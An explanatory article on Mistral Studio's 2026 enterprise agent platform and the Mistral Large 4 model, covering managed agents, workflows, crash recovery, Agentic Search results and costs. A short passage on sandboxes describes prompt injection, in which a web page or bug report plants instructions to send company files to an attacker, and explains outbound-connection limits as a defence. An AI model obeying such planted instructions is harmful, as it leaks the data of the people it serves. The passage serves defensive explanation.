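# Mistral Studio and Mistral Large 4: an enterprise agent platform built on an open-weight model

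## Mistral, its largest model and the November 2026 release of Studio

Mistral Studio is a platform on which companies build, run and monitor software that relies on AI models. Its developer, the French company Mistral, trains its own models and publishes many of them for anyone to download. Mistral expanded Studio considerably on 5 November 2026, according to WATTBA's Dutch news report *Mistral breidt bedrijfsplatform uit met AI-agents die onder toezicht zelfstandig werken* (2026). It advertised the new version together with its largest model, Mistral Large 4, which it nicknames "Le Chonk" and had released for download a week earlier.

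According to its news feed (Mistral, 2026), Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, opened a developer service called La Plateforme that December, and added a chatbot, Le Chat, in February 2024. *Mistral AI takes on Google with enterprise AI Studio* (Çıtak, 2025) reported that a funding round in September 2025 valued the company at €11.7 billion and made its three founders billionaires.

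Mistral now sells more than access to models. Vibe, which replaced Le Chat in May 2026, is an assistant for office work and coding. Forge lets companies adapt models to their own data. Customers can also reserve GPUs, the chips that run AI models, in European data centres. Large industrial firms are an important market for Mistral. In May 2026 it announced partnerships with Airbus, BMW and ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, according to heise online's *Mistral's chatbot is now called "Vibe" and gains new capabilities*.

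All of this reflects what Mistral calls "sovereign AI", the idea that an organisation should control the AI it depends on rather than rent it from a supplier who can change the terms or cut it off. Mistral describes its models as ones "you own and control". When Studio first came out, VentureBeat's *Mistral launches its own AI Studio for quick development* said the likely buyers were companies uneasy about US politics and companies with large European operations that would prefer a local supplier to an American or Chinese giant.

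### Open weights, inference and tokens

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted repeatedly during training to improve the model's output. A model has open weights when its developer publishes that file. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, train it further and keep it indefinitely, though the licence may restrict what they do with it. The developer may well keep the training data private.

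A closed model stays on the developer's machines and customers send requests to it over the internet, so they depend on the developer's timetable as well as its prices. Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) has a small example from the company's own hosted service. On 29 September 2026, Mistral posted a notice that it would retire OCR 4.0, a model that reads scanned documents, the next day. It offered a successor at the same price, so perhaps few customers minded. Customers who download a model and run it themselves can keep using it, because nobody else can retire their copy.

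Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Models process text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and providers usually charge for inference by the million tokens. Since the weights of Mistral Large 4 came out, Mistral has charged $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, according to Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements. At those prices, summarizing a 10,000-token contract in 1,000 tokens costs 0.7 cents for the input and 0.21 cents for the output, or 0.91 cents in total. A customer who downloads the weights pays no such fee but has to supply the machines, electricity and engineers.

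### Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 has about one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, according to Mistral's announcement of the model. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which many of the network's layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Large 4 therefore does roughly a twentieth of the arithmetic of an ordinary network of its size, which uses every parameter for every token, and this makes it much cheaper to run. It still needs memory for all trillion parameters, about a terabyte at one byte each, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. The model accepts images as well as text, and its context window, the amount of material it can take in at once, is one million tokens. To train the model, which did not build on an earlier one, Mistral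 used 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell GPUs at data centres it runs in Europe. The training data covered more than 160 languages.

### From AI Studio to the November release

Studio is about a year older than the model. Mistral launched it as AI Studio on 24 October 2025 to replace La Plateforme, and has since shortened the name. Çıtak described the aim as taking enterprise customers from experiments with AI to reliable everyday use. The *Platform overview* page of Mistral's technical documentation describes Studio as "the developer console", where programmers create access keys, try out prompts, build agents, run evaluations and monitor their usage.

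The November release builds partly on Connectors and Workflows, which both arrived in spring 2026. Connectors are registered links that let AI software use an outside system such as Slack or GitHub. Mistral's news feed dates them to 22 May, but it gives the same date for Mistral Medium 3.5, which the company's changelog records on 28 April. The feed has probably re-dated both, so Connectors more likely arrived in April. The date for Workflows, 27 April, is more certain. Workflows lets developers write a business process as code and have Studio carry it out step by step. The Decoder's *Mistral AI takes on enterprise AI orchestration with Workflows* named six organisations that were using it from the start, including ASML, the French employment agency France Travail and La Banque Postale.

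Over the summer Mistral mostly added administrative controls of the sort a bank's security department asks about. On 24 June it let administrators decide which workspaces may use which connector, and switch off individual tools. By then it had more than 60 ready-made connectors, according to Mistral's *Bringing more control over your connectors*. On 9 July, according to Mistral's *Version control for prompts & skills in Studio*, it began keeping numbered versions of prompts and of skills, the written procedures that tell an agent how a team does a job. The update responded to a complaint that most enterprises could not tell which version of a prompt their AI was running.

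Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, at half price for the first two weeks, and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, it had security companies, vetted partners and state authorities red-team the model, deliberately looking for harmful uses and failures. These testers had a version with fewer restrictions and more capability in cybersecurity.

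Mistral released the weights on 29 October, the day Euronews published *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). They differ from those of the earlier preview because Mistral had put the model through three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs. Mistral reported large gains in coding and defensive security. It also gave users low, medium and high settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. Anyone comparing test results for Large 4 needs to check which version was tested.

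A week later, on 5 November, Mistral announced the expansion of Studio.

### What the November release added

Mistral divides the work of an enterprise's AI among three kinds of software. An agent is a model placed in a program that lets it use tools and decide its own next step. A workflow is a process written as code with fixed rules, though a model or an agent may do some of the steps. An app has its own sign-in and access controls, and employees open it to use agents and workflows. Mistral built one of each for its own staff. Its engineers have an agent that starts investigating when a technical alarm goes off, its product staff have a workflow that sorts feedback, and the managers who staff customer projects have an app that suggests suitable colleagues.

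The announcement covered six areas of the platform:

- Managed agents. Developers could already build agents with Mistral's tools, and the changelog lists an Agents API as early as July 2024. What Mistral now adds is the machinery underneath, so that a developer writes the agent and Studio runs it. Developers can give an agent skills, a sandbox (an isolated computer environment where it can run code) and subagents to which it can pass parts of a task.
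- Apps. Studio provides the hosting, the sign-in and the access controls. Teams can assemble an app from components that their company has already approved, which leaves less new code for the security reviewers.
- Workflows. An event in another company system can now start one, and a visual graph shows its logic.
- Company context. Apps can search a firm's documents and draw on information that it keeps in Studio for several applications to share. Mistral gives less detail here than on the other points.
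- Observability, meaning the ability to see what a running system did. For each run Studio keeps a trace, a record of the calls to the model, the use of tools and the approvals that people gave.
- Evaluation. Before they release a change to a prompt, a model or a tool, teams can test it on their own data.

Mistral also introduced a server that connects Studio to coding assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving AI models access to tools and data. A developer can have Vibe or a rival assistant write an agent or an app, test it on a laptop and send it to Studio with one command.

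Most of the new parts, including agents and apps, are in public preview, as WATTBA noted, which means companies can use them while Mistral finishes them. A cautious buyer would want to know which parts have left preview before relying on them for anything important.

### The customers and partners

Mistral named seven organisations that "already use Studio in production". Three use it for their own business: the Spanish bank ABANCA, the French bank BNP Paribas and the French shipping group CMA CGM. The other four, Accenture, Alten, Capgemini and Tata Consultancy Services, are consulting and engineering firms that build systems for clients, so they are as much a sales channel for Mistral as they are customers.

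The statements Mistral published alongside the list vary in how well they support the phrase "in production". The most concrete is from Julien Smadja, CMA CGM's vice-president for AI, who lists systems that run on Studio for releasing cargo, helping customers and handling transport orders. Alten's representative describes what the firm will build for clients and adds that it is training its developers on the platform. Capgemini says that Studio "aims to" let the firm decide which systems agents can reach. Both firms may have working systems that they chose not to describe. Based on these statements, the evidence of production use is good for CMA CGM and the two banks, but thin for at least two of the consultancies.

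### Full control, and a model for free

Mistral promises "full control over your models, data and infrastructure" in the one-line description of its announcement. The French version, *Le Chonk apporte l'intelligence. Studio la met au travail*, offers customers only "le contrôle" of the same three things, without the word "full".

Control over the model, the data and the infrastructure should be examined separately, because a customer can have one without the others. Control over a model might mean being able to inspect it, retrain it and keep using it if Mistral raised its prices or disappeared. Control over data depends on who holds the documents, prompts and traces, and who can read them. Control over infrastructure depends on whose machines do the work, including scheduling steps and recording each process's progress. Studio can run in Mistral's cloud, in a VPC (a virtual private cloud,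 a customer's isolated section of a public cloud) or on a customer's own premises, and the customer's control may differ for each.

The two banks already differ in how they run Studio. BNP Paribas says it runs Studio on its own infrastructure. ABANCA runs Studio in its own cloud environment, but "with inference provided by Mistral", so Mistral runs the model. ABANCA's head of data engineering still says the bank retains control over its infrastructure and over access to sensitive customer data. He may be right, but ABANCA's control is of a different kind from BNP Paribas's.

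It is also commercially puzzling that Mistral has given away the weights of Large 4, which it calls its "largest and most capable model to date". Mistral says organisations can use and improve the model "without depending on Mistral to serve it through an API", that is, without sending requests to Mistral's servers. A company with the hardware and staff could download the weights, run them with free software, build its agents with somebody else's tools and never pay Mistral anything. Under the licence, only businesses that sell access to hosted models need a separate agreement.

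Since September 2026, Mistral has offered GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own paid service, so it earns money from weights that another company published. With Large 4, Mistral is publishing the weights itself, and it expects enterprises to pay for Studio, hosted inference, customisation through Forge and its engineers' time. The announcement does not make it obvious why they would pay for these when the model, the most expensive part, is free.

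## Agents: a model that chooses its next step

A copy of Mistral Large 4 on a customer's own machines takes in text and images and produces text. It needs a separate program to look up an account, run a test or send a message. Mistral supplies such a program with Studio, but the program is not included with the downloadable weights.

Mistral's *Managed Agents*, the developer guide to this part of Studio, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the program around the model that sends it the conversation so far, runs the tools it picks and records each step. When Mistral launched an earlier agent product in May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison called an agent "a system prompt plus a bundle of tools running in a loop" in *Build AI agents with the Mistral Agents API*. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

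### One turn of the loop

A turn runs from a message to the agent's answer. Mistral illustrates one with an invented bank, whose monitoring system flags a customer's transfer of €9,800 to a new account in the United Arab Emirates. The sum is 8.5 times his largest payment of the past twelve months. The system sends the alert to a payment review agent, and the turn goes like this:

1. The alert arrives as a message.
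2. The harness sends it to the model, along with the developer's instructions and descriptions of the available tools.
3. The model replies with either an answer or a request for a tool. A request is a short piece of structured text, which might name a tool for reading account histories and give the customer's number.
4. The harness runs the tool and sends the result to the model, which again either answers or requests a tool.
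5. Once the model answers, the harness returns the answer to the bank and the turn ends.

In this case the model repeats the loop to check the alert, the account history, the customer's identity file, the sanctions lists and news about the recipient. Then it requests a tool that opens a case, which the harness runs only after an analyst approves the request. The bank's developers did not program that order. If the account history suggested that the customer was buying a flat in Dubai, the model could check that first, if it had a suitable tool.

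The model stores nothing between requests, so the harness must send the whole conversation each time. The cost of a turn therefore grows faster than its length. If the instructions and first message take 5,000 tokens and each of 20 tool calls adds 2,000, the conversation grows to 45,000 tokens. Over 21 requests, however, the harness sends a total of 525,000 tokens, which costs about 37 cents at Large 4's input price. Mistral offers prompt caching, which should lower the cost by reusing earlier computation when several requests begin with the same text. Developers can also limit the number of steps in a turn.

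### What a developer can add

The simplest addition is a tool that the developer writes as a Python function. Mistral lets developers choose the message the model gets when the function fails. A model that gets "no customer has this number" can try another number, but if it gets a page of error codes, it may just repeat the call.

For outside systems such as Slack, the developer lists a connector or an MCP server, and the harness calls it like any other tool. Once an administrator shares a connector, later agents, workflows and apps can use it, according to the overview in Mistral's *Studio*. The developer must also decide whose access the agent uses. In one of Mistral's examples, a research agent searches the web with a single key that belongs to the whole workspace, so it doesn't act on behalf of any particular user. For an agent that reads employees' mail, each employee should sign in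 separately instead.

An agent loads a skill, a team's written procedure, only when a task needs it. If all skills were in the agent's standing instructions, a company with 50 procedures of 2,000 tokens each would send 100,000 extra tokens with every request. This would cost 7 cents each time, and most of the procedures would be irrelevant to the task.

By default an agent has no computer to work on. A developer who wants it to run commands or edit files gives it a sandbox. On Mistral's cloud, each session gets a separate Linux container with its own files. Developers testing on their own machines can use a Docker container. They can also let the agent run commands directly on the machine, but then a mistaken command can delete anything the developer could.

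Developers also choose which outbound connections a sandbox may open. These limits matter mainly because an agent may read a web page or bug report in which an attacker has planted instructions, such as to send the company's files to some address. If the sandbox can reach only GitHub, that attempt fails. Studio can also attach a password or key to a permitted connection without revealing it inside the sandbox, so code running there cannot leak it. These measures don't rule out damage, because an agent with permission to write to GitHub could still publish the company's files there.

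Finally, an agent can start subagents, which work in parallel on parts of the job and report back to it. A subagent inherits some of its parent's configuration, but a developer can give it separate tools, and it can start further subagents. One approval policy can cover them all. Developers should check what each subagent inherits. For example, if an agent that reads customer accounts starts a subagent to write documentation, the subagent doesn't need access to those accounts.

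Subagents can save money as well as time, since each has a shorter conversation to resend. If four subagents split the 20 tool calls of the earlier example, and each starts from the same 5,000 tokens, together they send 240,000 tokens instead of 525,000. The parent's own requests add to that total.

### Sessions and crashes

Mistral calls the record of an agent's work a session. It has one entry for each message, tool call and result, grouped into turns. If an analyst asks a follow-up question the next morning, the agent can consult everything it found the day before. A message that arrives during a turn joins that turn, so a person can correct an agent without waiting for it to finish.

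While a developer is trying out an agent, the session exists only in the program's memory and is lost when the program stops. Once the developer deploys the agent with Studio, Mistral stores the session. If the machine running the harness then crashes, the turn resumes after the last completed model call or tool call, so the payment agent would not have to reread the account history. This is an example of durable execution, which Studio's workflows also rely on.

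A call that was under way when the machine crashed is harder to handle. The bank's system may already have opened the case, and if the harness runs the tool again, it could open a second one. Developers should write such tools so that a repeated call does no harm. Mistral's bank has a similar problem because its monitoring system sends the same alert twice, but the agent reviews it only once. Developers can give a session an idempotency key, an identifier that lets software recognise a repeated request.

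Mistral advertises agents that work "for hours or days", but by default a session ends after 24 hours. It ends sooner if, for four hours, no turn is running or the turn is only waiting for a person. Developers can raise both limits, and must do so for tasks that take several days.

### Building agents with a coding agent

Developers can leave much of this work to a coding agent, such as Vibe, Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. To put a finished agent on Mistral's cloud, the coding agent pushes the code to GitHub and runs `agents deploy`. Mistral then builds and hosts the agent.

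The Mistral MCP server gives the coding agent access to the company's Studio workspace. According to Mistral's *MCP*, the agent can use it to search the documentation, look through traces of earlier runs, write new versions of prompts and skills, and deploy workflows. *MCP* lists no tools for deploying managed agents, so developers still need the command for those. In its November announcement, Mistral conflated the server with the command, describing developers as building, testing and deploying "through" the server.

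The coding agent has the permissions of the developer's API key, the code that identifies the developer to Mistral. It never receives the values of stored passwords or the contents of documents in the company's libraries, but it can delete passwords and whole libraries if the key allows it. Mistral advises developers to set the agent to ask before it uses particular tools, which seems wise for any tool that can delete data.

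### Searching documents in several steps

Company documents contain the answers to many questions that employees ask an agent. The usual way to find them is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the documents into chunks and indexes them. For each question, it fetches a fixed number of the best-matching chunks, and the model answers from those in one pass. If the answer is elsewhere in the documents, the model can't look for it.

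In August 2026 Mistral released Agentic Search, which puts retrieval inside the agent's loop. According to Mistral's *Agentic Search*, the model begins with the same kind of search but can then open a promising chunk to read the surrounding text. It can also look for an exact word or phrase within that document, move forwards or backwards through it, or read a particular section. It then uses what it has learned to search the whole collection again, leaving out chunks it has already seen, and repeats these steps until it has enough evidence to answer.

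Mistral's *Introducing Agentic Search* (2026) gives an example that uses old US Treasury bulletins. The task was to find total spending on national defence in 1953 by adding up the monthly figures. A single search returned ten passages that covered only part of the year, and the model could not answer. With Agentic Search, the model ran a second search that mentioned the missing months and found a February 1954 bulletin with a table of all twelve. It added up the figures, which come to $44,463 million.

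Agentic Search is built into Studio's document libraries. Customers can also run Mistral's Search Toolkit on their own premises and give an agent the search tools through an MCP server. That server also has a tool for deleting documents from the index, and most agents that only answer questions should not have that tool.

### Mistral's test of Agentic Search

Mistral tested the method on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions on 368 company filings with the US financial regulator. The filings average about 147 pages. The test used the Search Toolkit with its default settings. A language model that Mistral had calibrated against human judgements marked the answers.

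The best-known result is a rise in accuracy from 26.7% to 86%. Mistral achieved it with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and also tested its own smaller Mistral Medium 3.5. Large 4 did not come out until October. Mistral has since deprecated GLM-5.2 in favour of GLM 5.3, according to Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), so new customers will use a different model from the one in the test.

Mistral ran each model with one-shot retrieval, in a loop where it could only search, and with the full set of tools for moving around inside documents. It did the same on OfficeQA Pro, a harder test with 133 questions about 696 Treasury bulletins, many of them scanned. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

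| Test | Model | Gain from repeated search | Further gain from navigation tools | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | GLM-5.2 | 52.6 | 6.7 | 59.3 |
| FinanceBench | Medium 3.5 | 47.3 | 8.7 | 56.0 |
| OfficeQA Pro | GLM-5.2 | 37.3 | 8.3 | 45.6 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Medium 3.5 | 19.6 | 7.5 | 27.1 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the model search more than once, which many other agent products also allow. The navigation tools are more distinctive to Agentic Search, and on FinanceBench they raised GLM-5.2's score from 119 to 129 correct answers out of 150. Luck could explain some of a gain that small, but both models improved on both tests, so the effect is probably real.

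Mistral calls its results "floors, not ceilings" because it did no tuning, but it did not tune the one-shot retrieval either, so the starting figure of 26.7% may also be low. A company that had spent months improving its search would presumably start from a higher figure and gain less. Even with all the tools, GLM-5.2 got only 51.9% on OfficeQA Pro, so its answers about scanned tables need checking.

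Mistral also advertises lower latency (the time users wait) and lower token use. On FinanceBench, the navigation tools cut the average time per question from 108 seconds to 71, and GLM-5.2 used a third fewer tokens. But these figures compare the full set of tools with the search-only loop. Mistral does not give the time for one-shot retrieval, which would normally be much faster because the model answers in one pass. A company that replaces ordinary retrieval with Agentic Search should expect better answers that take longer and cost more. Mistral recommends one-shot retrieval for direct lookups in short documents, high-volume search and questions where the answer's location is known in advance.

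A company might pay for software around a free model because the software may improve the model's results. GLM-5.2 scored 41.4% on OfficeQA Pro with Claude Code as its harness and 51.9% with Mistral's harness. Mistral attributes the lower figure to research by Kimi. If the two tests were otherwise alike, the harness accounts for the 10.5-point difference. This does not lock customers into Studio, though, because any agent that supports MCP can use the search tools.

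### Three hundred agents for three hundred issues

One of the larger examples in Mistral's documentation triages GitHub issues, sorting users' bug reports and feature requests by type and urgency. A popular project may have hundreds of unread issues. The example starts one agent for each open issue, 300 in all, and the agents work together through a message board that a person can watch live.

An agent in such a system might read its issue, find the relevant code and try to reproduce the bug in a sandbox. If it finds that the fault is in, say, date handling, it can post this on the board, where an agent with a similar report may recognise the same bug. No developer could list all the steps beforehand, because they depend on what each agent finds.

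Cloudflare used a comparable method on Astro, an open-source framework for building websites. *How we built a software factory to drive Astro's GitHub issue count* reports that isolated subagents helped reduce the number of open issues from over 200 to about 30, after "a lot of iteration". This is good evidence that agents can do useful triage on a real project, but it isn't evidence for Studio, because Cloudflare ran its subagents in GitHub's own automation service.

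But suppose the project only needs to label each issue as a bug, a feature request or a question. A short program can send each issue to the model once and store the label. Labeling 300 issues, with 5,000 tokens of input and 200 of output each, would cost about $1.20 on Large 4, or 60 cents at Mistral's half price for batches of requests that can wait. If 300 agents each made 20 tool calls, as in the earlier example, the input alone would cost about $110 before any savings from caching. That may still be cheap compared with a programmer's time, but a project that only needs labels would gain nothing from the extra spending.

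Cost is only one reason to prefer a fixed procedure. Mistral recommends an agent when each step depends on what the last one found, and a workflow for processes that follow defined business rules, such as routing support requests to the right team. OpenAI similarly suggests that developers use several agents at once to explore in parallel and to compare independent findings. It advises against this when the task is short, when the agents would compete to change the same thing, or when the steps must follow a fixed order.

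By these standards, Mistral's payment review agent is a doubtful example. A bank has to check the sanctions lists for every suspicious transfer, whatever the account history shows. A model that chooses the steps will probably make that check nearly every time, but a regulator would want it made every time. The bank would do better to write the compulsory checks as a workflow and use an agent only for the open-ended part, such as reading news about the recipient. Studio allows this combination.

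### Moving from the older Agents API

Developers who built agents with Mistral before November now have to rewrite some of their code. Mistral describes the Agents API that Willison wrote about as "about to be deprecated" and has moved the API's guides into a section for deprecated products. It tells developers to build new agents with the Agents SDK, the Python package behind managed agents.

According to Mistral's *Agents & Conversations*, an agent in the older API is a set of choices that Mistral stores under an identifier: a model, a name, instructions, tools and a few settings. The developer sends the identifier with a message, and Mistral runs the conversation and keeps its history unless the developer opts out. With the new SDK, an agent is a program in the customer's own project. Developers who switch must therefore turn their stored settings into code, and Mistral warns that some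 features do not carry over. Its migration guide covers the change one concept at a time.

Mistral is also about to deprecate another way of building agents. In Mistral's *Durable agents*, the agent's loop runs inside Workflows so that it can survive a crash. Managed agents can now survive a crash without a workflow. Workflows dates from April 2026, so developers who chose this method had little more than six months before Mistral began directing them elsewhere.

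The replacement is in public preview, and Mistral says updates can require customers to change their code. Mistral's two introductory examples load the SDK and read the agent's answer in different ways, perhaps because Mistral wrote them for different versions. A company whose older agents work well might reasonably wait until the preview ends, if Mistral keeps the old API running that long.

Having the weights does not help with this. A bank with its own copy of Large 4 could keep the model unchanged for ten years and still have to rewrite its agents whenever Mistral replaced the software they run on. The new SDK helps somewhat, because the agent's definition is now in the bank's own code, where its developers can read it, keep old versions and adapt it to another harness if necessary.

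## Workflows and apps: fixed processes and the people who use them

When a bank puts its compulsory sanctions check in a workflow, its developers write the steps as Python code, which fixes their order. A model or an agent may do the work inside a step, but it cannot skip the next one.

Mistral's developer guide *Workflows* gives the example of paying invoices. The workflow downloads an invoice, and a model picks out details such as the total. Ordinary code then checks the total against a limit to decide whether a person must approve the payment. The model doesn't set the limit, but if it misreads €90,000 as €9,000, the code will apply the approval rule to the wrong total.

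### Releasing a container

When a container reaches port, the shipping line has to release it before the recipient can collect it. One release can involve customs declarations, dangerous-goods classifications, safety inspections and the rules of several countries, according to Mistral's April 2026 launch announcement, *Workflows for work that runs the business*. If someone misses a step, the cargo may sit in the port or the company may break the law.

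The announcement describes a workflow that does this for "a customer", almost certainly CMA CGM. Three days earlier, Mistral's *CMA CGM streamlines global maritime operations with Mistral* (2026) had listed cargo release among the shipping group's uses of AI. CMA CGM's *AI Now Summit* also mentions "smart cargo release".

The workflow checks every shipping document against customs rules, looks for anomalies, flags anything that needs a person's approval, waits for that approval, then releases the cargo. The announcement does not specify which steps use a model. The table shows a plausible version of the workflow, with two preparatory steps added.

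| Step | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the shipping documents | Fixed code |
| 2 | Read the contents, weight and recipient from them | A model |
| 3 | Check these details against customs rules, for example that no declaration is missing | Fixed code |
| 4 | Look for anomalies | A model |
| 5 | Wait for a reviewer if step 3 or 4 flagged anything | A person |
| 6 | Release the cargo | Fixed code |

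Fixed code suits step 3 because customs rules are explicit. Step 4 needs judgement. A declaration might say "household goods" while the packing list includes electric scooters, whose lithium batteries count as dangerous goods. Nobody could write a rule for every such mismatch, but a model can recognise many of them.

In this version the reviewer sees only flagged shipments, so if the model misses the scooters, the container leaves unchecked. A careful company would add a fixed rule to the code that sends some shipments to a reviewer whatever the model finds, such as the first few from any new customer.

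Mistral says in the announcement that its customer can automate cargo release "end to end", but on the customer page it says only that its AI is "assisting with" the task. The second description seems more accurate for any shipment that a person has to approve.

### How a run survives a crash

A release can take days, during which a machine may restart or a network connection may fail. Mistral built Workflows on Temporal, an open-source engine for durable execution that Netflix, Stripe and Salesforce also use.

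Developers divide the program into workflow code and activities. The workflow code defines the order of the steps, the branches and the waits. Activities handle every interaction with anything outside the workflow code, such as reading a file, querying a database or calling a model. A program called a worker runs both. Each time an activity finishes, a separate orchestration service adds the result to the run's event history.

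Suppose the worker crashes during step 4 of the cargo release:

1. Step 1 finishes, and the history records where the documents are.
2. Step 2 finishes, and the history records the contents, weight and recipient.
3. Step 3 finishes, and the history records that the shipment passed the customs rules.
4. Step 4 starts, but the worker's machine loses power before the model answers. The history has no result for this step.
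5. Another worker receives the history and runs the workflow code from the beginning. For steps 1 to 3 it takes the results from the history and does not repeat the work.
6. The code reaches step 4 again. Since there is no result to reuse, the worker calls the model.
7. The model flags the scooters, the history records its answer, and the run continues to steps 5 and 6.

Rerunning the code against the history is called replay. It works only if the code is deterministic, meaning that it requests the same steps in the same order each time. Temporal's *Workflow Determinism* states the requirement more formally: a workflow must produce the same sequence of commands whenever it is given the same history.

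Workflow code that reads the system clock directly can fail on replay. Suppose the code sends shipments to the day team before 6 p.m. and to the night team afterwards. A run that starts at 5:58 selects the day team. If a worker replays it at 6:03, the code selects the night team, which doesn't match the history, and the run fails. Developers should instead use Mistral's clock function, which gives the same time on replay.

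By default, Mistral's software catches such mistakes as soon as they occur. Developers can turn this protection off, but Mistral's concepts page, *Workflows*, strongly advises against it. Without the protection, the error may appear only when a worker next restarts, often hours or days later.

Models are not deterministic, so calls to them belong in activities. If the machine had crashed during step 5, the new worker would have reused the model's recorded answer about the scooters. But this makes only the order of steps predictable. If the company ran the workflow twice on the same documents, the model could flag the shipment in one run and pass it in the other.

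Developers also have to be careful when they change a workflow while runs are in progress. If they insert a new check before step 3, a run already waiting at step 5 may no longer match its history when a worker replays it. They can reset a stuck run to an earlier point, and it continues from there with the current code but loses all progress made after that point.

### Retries, and actions that happen twice

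If an activity fails, Studio retries it. Developers set the number of attempts and how quickly the pauses between them grow. Retries work well for temporary faults, such as a customs database that is down for a minute.

Developers should give every activity a time limit, because a crashed worker cannot report its own failure. According to Mistral's *Activities*, an activity that stops responding blocks the run indefinitely if it has no time limit. For long activities, developers can add heartbeats, which are regular signals that the worker is still running and can also include its progress. If a worker is halfway through a large file and its heartbeats stop for, say, 30 seconds, Studio gives the activity to another worker, which can continue from the last reported position.

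Retries can repeat an action, as they can for agents. If the worker crashes just after the port's system accepts the release in step 6, Studio will send the release again, so the activity should check whether the container already has a release before sending one.

A retry does not help when the model gives a wrong answer, because Studio still treats the activity as successful. InfoQ's *Mistral AI Introduces Workflows for Orchestrating Enterprise AI Processes* quotes a practitioner, Des Raj C., who says the hard part is "deciding what happens when an agent is half-right". Raj says regulated companies need a way to undo actions, points where people approve them, audit trails, and a clear owner for each action. Workflows provides the approval points and audit trails. Developers have to handle undoing actions themselves, because resetting a run does not reverse its effects outside Studio, such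 as the departure of a shipping container.

Because Temporal is open source, a company could run it without Mistral. The company would need to rewrite the parts of its workflows that use Mistral's package and replace the features Mistral added, including live streaming of a model's output and the record of each run in Studio. A company with experienced engineers could probably do this, so durable execution alone is not a strong reason to pay for Studio.

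### Waiting for a person

At step 5 the workflow needs a reviewer's answer. A developer can request it with one line of code, `wait_for_input()`, and the reviewer can reply in Vibe or another connected program.

If the approval comes from another system, the developer can use a signal, a message that an outside program sends to a running workflow. Studio rejects signals with missing, extra or wrongly typed fields, according to Mistral's *Signals*. A signal returns no response, so if the reviewer's screen needs to confirm that the workflow has processed the approval, the developer should use an update, which returns one.

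A waiting workflow uses no computing power, because the history contains everything a worker needs to resume it. By default, Studio cancels any workflow still running an hour after it started, even if it is waiting, although Mistral's announcement says a workflow waits "for as long as it takes".

It is easy to forget to raise Studio's default one-hour limit on workflows. A sample workflow in Mistral's *Waiting for Conditions* gives a reviewer 24 hours to approve a request but does not raise the limit, so Studio would cancel the workflow after one hour.

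Suppose the workflow flags a container at 6 p.m. on Friday and the reviewer returns at 8 a.m. on Monday. The run has to last at least 62 hours. The developer can allow seven days with one setting, and should also decide what happens if nobody answers. For cargo, the safe choice is to keep holding the container and send a reminder.

### Limits on size and time

The one-hour limit is easy to raise. Some of the others affect how developers design a workflow.

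| What Studio limits | Limit | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Total life of a run | 1 hour by default | Set a longer limit |
| Workflow code between two activities | 2 seconds | Move heavy computation into an activity |
| Input or output of a workflow or activity | 2 MB each | Store the data elsewhere and pass a reference |
| History of one run | 51,200 events or 50 MB | Start a new history and carry over the current state |

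A few scanned pages can exceed 2 MB, so the cargo workflow would soon reach that limit. Temporal's *External Storage* gives the same default limit and warns that smaller payloads can still cause problems, because the history keeps every activity's input and output. An activity that receives 2 MB and returns 2 MB adds 4 MB, so about a dozen would fill a 50 MB history.

The usual solution is to keep the scans in the company's own cloud storage and pass only their location from step to step. Mistral's *Payload offloading* offers two ways to automate this. Developers can mark a large field, such as the text of a document, so that one activity uploads it, the next downloads it, and the workflow code receives only the reference. They can also have Studio's software move anything above 2 MB into storage. With this second method, the workflow code can read the data itself, but a worker has to download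 all of it again at every replay, which can delay the run or make activities time out. Mistral recommends marking fields where possible.

Compression sometimes makes both unnecessary. According to Mistral's *Compression*, the limit applies to the compressed size. Compressing should help with long text but not much with scans, since most image formats are already compressed.

Studio never deletes the stored files, so the company has to set an expiry period for them. Mistral suggests matching how long Studio keeps workflow records, which is 30 days by default. If the company chose two days, its storage might delete a shipping document while the run was still waiting for the reviewer.

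### Workflow graphs and plain-language descriptions

The people who know customs rules best often cannot read Python. Mistral added two features in 2026 that may help them. One is the workflow graph in Studio, which displays the steps and branches as a diagram. A customs specialist could use it to confirm that the dangerous-goods check comes before the release, but it would not show how well the model does that check.

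Specialists can also describe a process in plain language in the web version of Vibe's coding mode, and a coding agent writes the workflow. Mistral says the agent can "write, test, and deploy" it, but elsewhere presents the result as a first version for developers to refine. A workflow for something like cargo release needs that refinement. The specialist may not mention what should happen when the customs database is down or a reviewer is on holiday, because a human colleague would know. The agent has to guess, and someone should check its guesses before the workflow releases real containers.

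### Apps, and how employees reach them

Besides sign-in and access controls, an app has its own backend, according to Mistral. The backend runs on a server, stores data, and starts agents and workflows. Most apps also have screens where people review results and correct the AI.

An app for cargo release might show each reviewer the flagged shipments for their port, with the conflicting documents side by side and buttons to release or hold. It might also let managers reassign cases. Mistral provides the sign-in system, but the developer has to decide which employees may approve what.

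Developers start with a preset or choose the capabilities they want, then try the app on their own machines. They deploy a tested version of the code with `mistral deploy`. The app runs on Mistral's cloud, even if the company runs its agents and workflows itself. Publishing it to Vibe is a separate step, after which employees can open it from the assistant they already use.

Many workflows don't need an app. A developer can publish one in Vibe as an assistant, which employees start from an ordinary conversation. Mistral's *Conversational Workflows* explains that employees can supply information and follow the workflow's progress in the same conversation. The workflow can show forms with choices, file uploads and buttons to accept or decline, along with a checklist that updates as steps finish. The developer may have to adapt an existing workflow first, because Vibe requires results in a particular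 format.

Employees can also start workflows from Studio, which generates an input form from the workflow's code. Other programs can start them through Mistral's API, according to Mistral's *What is Mistral Workflows?*. Developers can schedule them, for example to run every night.

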